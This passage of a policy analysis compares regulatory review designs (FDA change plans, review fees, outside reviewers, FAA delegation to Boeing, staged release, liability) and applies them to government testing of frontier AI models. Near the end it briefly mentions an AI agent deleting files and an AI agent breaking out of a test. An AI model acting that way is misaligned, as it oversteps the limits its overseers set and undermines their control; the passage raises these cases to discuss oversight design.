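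In the discussion paper, the FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterward. Innolitics, a consultancy that works with device makers, welcomes the idea in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* because companies would save time and money while the agency got more evidence. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that the FDA has offered this trade in earlier guidance but has been reluctant to make it in practice. Its caution is understandable, since a company has less reason to produce unfavorable evidence quickly once its product is on sale. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the discussion paper drew more than 500 comments with competing advice.

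### A change plan for an AI model

The same approach could save government testers from repeating a full evaluation every time a developer updates a frontier model. By the earlier estimate, the US testing center could spend about 570 staff hours on each of about 30 releases a year. If 20 of those releases were routine updates that needed only 100 hours each, the center could spend about 1,500 hours on each of the other ten.

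The FDA's examples suggest which changes a plan might cover:

| Change to the model | Agree in advance? | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining to reduce factual errors or needless refusals | Yes | Dangerous capabilities and resistance to misuse stay within agreed limits |
| A faster or cheaper version | Yes | Its safeguards withstand the same attacks as the original's |
| A higher score on a dangerous capability than the plan allows | No | Testers judged the risks of a less capable model |
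| New tools, such as internet access or the ability to run code | No | The same model can now do more harm |
| Weaker safeguards, or looser ones for a new group of users | No | Users can reach abilities that the safeguards had blocked |
| Release of the model's weights | No | The developer can't withdraw the model afterward |
| A different test or scoring method | No | Testers can't compare the results with earlier ones |

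Even a routine update needs limits on more than one measure. Retraining that stops a model from refusing harmless chemistry questions may also lead it to answer dangerous ones. The plan for the hospital alarm addresses a similar conflict, since a maker could easily reduce false alarms by letting the software miss more emergencies.

The most important difference from a medical device is that a general AI model has no narrow intended use. The alarm's maker had to file again because it wanted to advertise a new ability, but a criminal can use a model's new ability even if the developer doesn't advertise it or know about it. A plan for an AI model would therefore have to reopen review based on test results rather than the developer's stated purpose for the model.

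Testers can measure only the abilities they have thought to test, so a routine update could pass every agreed check and still introduce an unexpected danger. Fully evaluating a few routine updates, chosen at random, would give testers a chance to find it. These audits are effective because frontier developers file repeatedly. If testers chose one routine update in five, a developer that filed four a year would have a 59% chance of facing at least one full evaluation that year.

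A plan would help least when models are improving fastest. If it compared every version with the original, a few months of progress could use up the agreed margin, and nearly every update would then need a new review. If it compared each version only with the one before, a developer could make a large advance in small steps without triggering a new review. Comparing with the original is safer, but testers would have to expect many plans to expire within a year.

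The FDA can hold a device maker to its change plan because the agency authorized the plan and the maker generally can't sell a device that departs from it. American testers of frontier models have no such power. A developer could agree to a change plan in its voluntary testing agreement but could still release a model that broke the plan.

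## Paying for review, sharing it and setting the clock

An agency that reviews 200 of 1,600 filings leaves 1,400 unexamined, however well it chooses the 200. To examine more, it needs more reviewers, and either taxpayers or the companies that file must pay for them.

### Fees that grow with the filings

Suppose a review takes 40 hours and costs $150 an hour, or $6,000 in total. An agency with a fixed budget of $1.2 million can pay for 200 reviews, no matter how many filings arrive. If companies instead pay $6,000 with each filing, 1,600 filings bring in $9.6 million, enough to review them all.

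If the agency needs a year to hire and train reviewers, most of the first year's extra filings still have to wait. But the agency will already have collected the fees for reviewing them, so it can afford to clear the queue even if filings then fall back to 200. This works only if the agency is allowed to save unspent fees. The FDA carries over a balance of device fees and discusses it at quarterly performance meetings.

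Fees per filing help an agency less when its work grows for reasons other than more filings. At $37,000 each, the 192 premanufacture notices the EPA received in fiscal 2024 would bring in about $7 million, less than a tenth of that year's budget for chemical review. Fee income also falls when companies send fewer new notices, even if the agency still has work to do on old ones.

A fee on each filing also gives companies a reason to cover more products in each one. An exchange that paid $6,000 per certification would have even more reason to certify a broad template and add the details later. The CFTC could charge for each distinct kind of contract, but then its staff would have to decide which contracts were distinct.

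The more serious worry is that a regulator may come to depend on the companies it regulates. Fees that the industry helps to negotiate pay for about four-fifths of the staff in the FDA's main device review office. An agency funded this way may hesitate to make demands that would lose it the industry's support. No study discussed so far isolates this effect, and an agency funded by appropriations can come under political pressure too. Charging the same fee whatever the decision removes the most obvious incentive to approve. Excluding the companies from negotiations over review targets would reduce their influence further, though they might then resist paying.

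For AI models, the cost of a review is small compared with the developers' revenue. The FDA spends 2,077 hours on a high-risk device. At IFP's estimate of staff costs, that many hours of testing would cost about $450,000, and thirty such reviews a year would cost $13.6 million. An annual levy would better suit the work of building new tests, which continues even in a year with few releases. But with only five or so developers paying, each would supply about a fifth of the money, and a dispute with one could force layoffs unless the levy were compulsory.

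### Outside reviewers of medical devices

An agency can also let companies hire outside reviewers. Since 1997, makers of eligible devices have been able to send their 510(k)s to an accredited private organization, which reviews each file and forwards it to the FDA with a recommendation. The FDA then has 30 days to decide.

Few device makers use third-party review. According to the FDA's *Third Party Review Organization Performance Report* (2026), the agency accepted 77 third-party filings in fiscal 2023, 68 in 2024 and 67 in 2025, when it received more than 4,000 510(k)s. Two of the nine accredited organizations handled about 96% of the third-party filings. *Study Shows Extended FDA Clearance Time for Medical Devices*, from In Compliance Magazine, puts use of the program at 14% of eligible filings.

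Outside reviewers recommended clearance for all 233 filings that had reached a final outcome by March 2026. A reviewer can make the company fix a weak file before forwarding it, and the count leaves out files that never reached the FDA, so this record doesn't necessarily mean the reviews were lax. The agency sent 64 requests for more information on the 233 filings, whereas it sends one on about two-thirds of ordinary filings, so the outside reviewers seem to have settled many questions in advance.

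The FDA still refused nine of the 212 filings on which it made a clearance decision, about 4%, the same rate as for ordinary 510(k)s. Nine refusals are too few for a precise comparison, and the two groups may include different kinds of devices, but there is no sign that a favorable outside review made a filing safer for the FDA to clear without reading it.

Makers also save little time. In fiscal 2023 to 2025, a decision took an average of 141 to 158 days from the day the outside reviewer received the file, about as long as an ordinary 510(k) takes.

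If filings overloaded the agency, its own check of outside reviews would become the bottleneck. If checking an outside review took 10 hours instead of 40, the model agency could handle 800 filings a year, four times as many as before, but 1,600 would still produce a queue. Citeline's *Third-Party Review* describes an FDA plan to stop substantially re-reviewing almost all of these files within three years. That would remove the bottleneck, but it would also remove the step at which the FDA refused the nine devices.

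### When the reviewers are scarce

The European Union relies much more heavily on outside reviewers. Makers of most medical devices above the lowest risk class need a certificate from a notified body, an organization that a national authority has designated to assess devices. The maker chooses and pays the body, and can't sell a new device until the body issues the certificate.

Demand attracted new assessors. The *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) by Team-NB, the designated bodies' trade association, shows that the number of bodies rose from 18 in 2020 to 42 in 2023. By February 2026 there were 52 for ordinary medical devices, according to the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026). But a newly designated body does not immediately have the capacity of an established one. Of the 41 bodies that Team-NB surveyed,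 two had issued more than 1,000 certificates each and 33 had issued fewer than 300.

Makers still wait a long time for certificates. Of the bodies that had issued certificates for a maker's quality system, 62% said a new one typically took 13 to 18 months. Where the maker also needed a certificate for the product, 41% said it took more than 18 months. These times start when the maker and the body sign a contract, and reaching a contract took more than two months in about a third of cases.

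Makers had filed about 32,000 applications by February 2026, and the bodies had issued about 18,000 certificates. The difference overstates the queue because it includes withdrawn and refused applications and changes to existing certificates. The gap also seems to have stopped growing. The bodies issued about 5,800 certificates in the year to February 2026, up from 5,200 the year before, and the gap narrowed, although some of that came from changes in how a few bodies count.

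Makers contribute to the delay by sending incomplete applications. Only 14 of the 52 bodies said that more than half of the submissions they received were complete. The Austrian National Public Health Institute also asked the bodies why they refused applications. They rarely cited a lack of staff, so the shortage mainly causes delays rather than refusals.

More than half of the EU's device companies have cut their product ranges, according to a consultancy study that RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* cites. The study attributes the cuts to the complexity of the rules, so shorter queues alone might not bring those products back. Private assessment moved the overload from a public agency to a market, where capacity took years to grow because assessors need official designation and experienced staff.

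### Boeing's employees as the FAA's reviewers

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets employees of some aircraft makers do certification work on its behalf. The maker pays them, but they are supposed to represent the FAA. In principle, the agency hands over familiar, low-risk work and keeps its own engineers for designs that are new or critical to safety.

The volume of submissions was one reason for the FAA to delegate more certification work. FAA's *ACMT* (2015), a set of consultants' slides for the agency's certification managers, shows Boeing forecasting that its submissions would grow by 15% a year while the FAA's headcount stayed flat. Boeing was already handling 82% of its certification work, up from 39% around 2006. Actual submissions in the first half of 2015 seem to have been about a quarter below Boeing's own forecast.

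Delegation also created work for FAA staff, who had to read the certification plans. In a sample of Cessna projects, the average plan grew from 236 pages to 5,248 after the company joined the current delegation program.

In 2013, the FAA delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before the plane was certified, Boeing had 79 of 91, according to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Final Committee Report*. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

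Boeing's representatives had raised some of the relevant concerns inside the company but did not pass them to the FAA, and no rule required them to. In a November 2016 company survey, 39% of the representatives said they had experienced "undue pressure." The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, even though the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process. It also found that FAA engineers struggled to balance their own certification work with overseeing Boeing's.

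Overload explains only part of this. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee also found that senior FAA managers sometimes sided with Boeing against the agency's own experts, which more engineers would not have prevented. Still, delegation can be safe. The FAA has used it for more than 50 years, and US airlines had one passenger death from 2010 to 2018. The problem with the MAX was that the FAA delegated tasks it should have kept and had no reliable way to learn what Boeing's reviewers knew.

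The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Aviation Administration Oversight of Boeing* (2024) reports that the FAA planned to continue relying heavily on delegation because it has trouble recruiting, training and keeping inspectors.

More recently, the FAA tested one kind of delegation before restoring it. It had stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for finished MAX planes in 2019 and for 787s in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued them in alternating weeks. After eight months of comparable results, the FAA (2026) gave the work back to Boeing in July. The test was sensible because it compared Boeing's decisions with the FAA's on the same production line. But it covered whether a finished plane is safe and matches its approved design, whereas the MCAS problem was in the design itself.

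### Who should choose and pay the assessor

Notified bodies and the FDA's outside reviewers depend on makers for business, and Boeing's representatives depended on Boeing for their careers. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) shows how much such ties can matter. It reports an experiment on 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution.

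The researchers and the state regulator changed the arrangement for about half the plants, chosen at random. They assigned auditors to these plants randomly and paid them a flat fee from a central pool. An independent team repeated 20% of the readings without warning, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old arrangement, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. The new one made such false readings 80% less likely. Auditors who worked for both groups at the same time reported more truthfully where the new rules applied, so the change did not just replace dishonest auditors with honest ones. Plants in the reformed group also cut their pollution.

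Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes only as a package, so nobody knows whether the lottery would have worked without the repeat readings. The old system already limited auditors to three years in a row at a plant and threatened to decertify those who cheated. Rotation is a common remedy for auditors who depend on the firms they audit, but it had not been enough here.

AI developers could pay for their audits through a similar pool. An official would draw each auditor by lot, and a second team would repeat part of the work. If there were six audits a year, repeating one in five would mean about one repeat a year. But a lottery achieves little if only two or three firms are qualified, especially if they also sell the developers other services. An AI audit also requires more judgment than a pollution reading, so two honest teams might disagree.

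The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes assessors that developers would not pay. In it, Mingyan Liu objects that the June executive order lets the director of the National Security Agency both set the classified standard for covered models and decide which models meet it. She suggests that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't rely on developers' money. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

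These centers already have secure facilities and technical staff, which a new auditing firm would need years to build. However, they depend on government money, so they may find it easier to contradict a developer than to contradict the agencies that fund them. Liu acknowledges that another reviewer adds time and cost. If the assessor took 10 of the 30 days the order allows, the government's testers would have to finish in the remaining 20 or work at the same time as the assessor.

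If releases multiplied, the centers could move staff from other projects faster than a small agency could hire. But their capacity would grow only if the government paid for more. Appointing more centers, like appointing more notified bodies, would not by itself increase the number of qualified specialists, and the centers would compete for them with the testing center and the developers.

### Default rules for an overloaded agency

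A legislature can also decide in advance what happens to filings that nobody has time to review. It could treat the regulator's silence as approval or refusal, allow provisional sale within limits, or extend the review deadline when the number of filings passes a set level.

The table applies four rules to the agency from earlier examples. The agency receives 1,600 filings a year, of which 32 are hazardous, and has time to review 200, chosen at random. Under the lengthening clock, the review period starts at 60 days and grows in proportion to the number of filings beyond the agency's capacity. If the agency has not responded by the end of that period, the product may be sold.

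| Rule | What happens to the 1,400 unreviewed products | Hazardous products among them |
|---|---|---|
| Silence permits sale | They go on sale without limit | 28 on sale |
| Silence blocks sale | They join the queue | 28 held back, with 1,372 harmless ones |
| Provisional sale of 5,000 units each | They go on sale in small numbers | 28 on sale, at most 140,000 units |
| Clock lengthens from 60 to 480 days | They go on sale after 16 months | 28 on sale, 14 months later than before |

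Provisional sale splits the burden of delay between the maker and the public. It suits smoke alarms if the maker records who bought each one and can replace them all. But the limit applies to each product, so total exposure still grows with the number of filings. At 5,000 units each, 1,400 products come to 7 million alarms. Provisional sale also doesn't shorten the queue. After a few years, makers that had reached the limit would press for a higher one, and officials with no time to review their products might agree. The EU chose a version of this in 2023, when it let many medical devices certified under its older rules stay on sale for several more years if their makers applied for new certificates in time and didn't significantly change the design.

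A lengthening clock helps with a surge but not with a permanent rise. Suppose 100 filings arrive at once and no more come for six months. Extending the clock from 60 to 180 days lets the agency review about 99 of them instead of 33. If 1,600 filings arrive every year, a longer clock delays every unreviewed product, but the agency still reviews only one in eight. REACH gave its agency extra time for dossiers that arrived just before a registration deadline, which is the situation the idea fits best.

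The trigger also has to resist abuse. A company could submit dozens of weak filings to lengthen its competitors' wait, so the count should include only filings that are complete and whose fees are paid. Officials shouldn't control the count, or they could extend the review period whenever they wanted more time.

The EPA must refund fees when its reviews are late, which gives it a reason to hurry. But when it is overloaded because it has too few staff, refunds take away money that could pay for reviewers. A refund from general tax revenue would compensate the company without delaying the next review.

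The default rule can also differ by product. If the agency's silence allowed the sale of thermometers but not of new heart valves, then when the agency was overloaded, thermometers would get less scrutiny and valves would have to wait. The agency could then move reviewers from thermometers to valves to shorten the wait.

### Caps and staged release

If 100 companies file with an agency that can review 200 filings a year, the law could cap each company at two. Every filing would get a full review, and companies would submit the products they valued most, which might not be the ones the public needs most. A cap also favors large companies that can file through subsidiaries. It encourages all companies to bundle several changes into one filing, and two very complicated filings can take longer to review than ten simple ones.

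The FAA has limited a company's output instead of its filings. After a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, the agency capped production at 38 planes a month, when Boeing was aiming for 50. The Congressional Research Service reports that the cap and a two-month strike cut the year's deliveries by about 20%. The FAA imposed the cap because of poor quality, not because it was overloaded, but the cap also slowed the flow of planes that inspectors had to check and gave Boeing a financial reason to improve.

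A cap of one major release per quarter would limit five frontier AI developers to 20 releases a year in total. Developers could respond by making bigger changes in each release, which would be harder to test. They might also use a capable model internally for longer before releasing it, which the cap wouldn't cover.

Under staged release, a product goes to a small group first and to more people as evidence accumulates. If *n* users in the first group have no serious incident, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n* (at 95% confidence). A trial of 1,000 users with no serious incident therefore can't rule out a rate of one in 400, which would mean serious harm to 2,500 people if a million later use the product.

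That calculation depends on the first users resembling the later ones. The trusted partners who get early access to an AI model are unlikely to use it to attack a hospital, so their good record is weak evidence of what criminals will do. A first stage is better at revealing accidents, such as an agent deleting files, than deliberate misuse.

Staging also multiplies decisions, so 1,600 products with three stages each could need 4,800. If products advance by default when the agency doesn't respond, an overloaded agency will let exposure grow without looking at the evidence. If they must wait for approval, they will pile up at every stage. A rule that automatically stops expansion when incident reports pass a set rate would need fewer staff, but it would give makers a reason not to report incidents.

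### When liability and recall can replace review

Liability is the design that a rise in filings affects least, because no official has to read anything before the sale. It works by making the company pay for the harm it causes, so that the company finds it worthwhile to prevent it. The benefit to the company of a precaution is roughly

*Δp* × *q* × min(*H*, *A*)

where *Δp* is the reduction in the chance of harm, *q* is the chance that a court makes the company pay, *H* is the cost of the harm and *A* is what the company is able to pay.

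Suppose a test would lower the chance of a $50 billion disaster from 2% to 1%, which makes it worth $500 million to society. A company with $5 billion can't lose more than that, so the test is worth at most $50 million to it, or $25 million if it expects to escape liability half the time. If the test costs $100 million, the company would rationally skip it, even though the benefit to society exceeds the cost. The liability backstop in OpenAI's federal plan has this weakness. Compulsory insurance would increase the money available for damages and give the insurer a reason to inspect the company, but insurers also limit how much they will cover.

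Liability can replace most prior review of event contracts, where the losses are in money. It is a much weaker substitute for prior review of persistent chemicals, because victims can rarely show which company harmed them, and that company may no longer exist.

The 737 MAX shows the limits of liability even where conditions look favorable. Boeing was rich, and investigators could trace a crash to a particular plane and its software. Boeing's managers surely did not want the accidents, which cost the company billions of dollars, but they had convinced themselves that the design was safe, and liability can't deter a mistake that a company doesn't know it is making.

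Recall also works only if someone acts in time. In December 2018, after the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix there could be 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, according to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee. The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash, in March 2019, killed 157 people. An agency that replaces prior review with incident reports therefore needs staff who can interpret a warning within days and managers willing to pull a profitable product from use on incomplete evidence.

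Duties to report incidents are most useful when small failures come before large ones. A few early failures of a hip implant can warn surgeons before they implant thousands more. An AI agent that breaks out of a test can likewise prompt its developer to fix the agent's controls. But if the first visible failure could be the disaster, as with a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, the report would arrive too late to replace a test before release.
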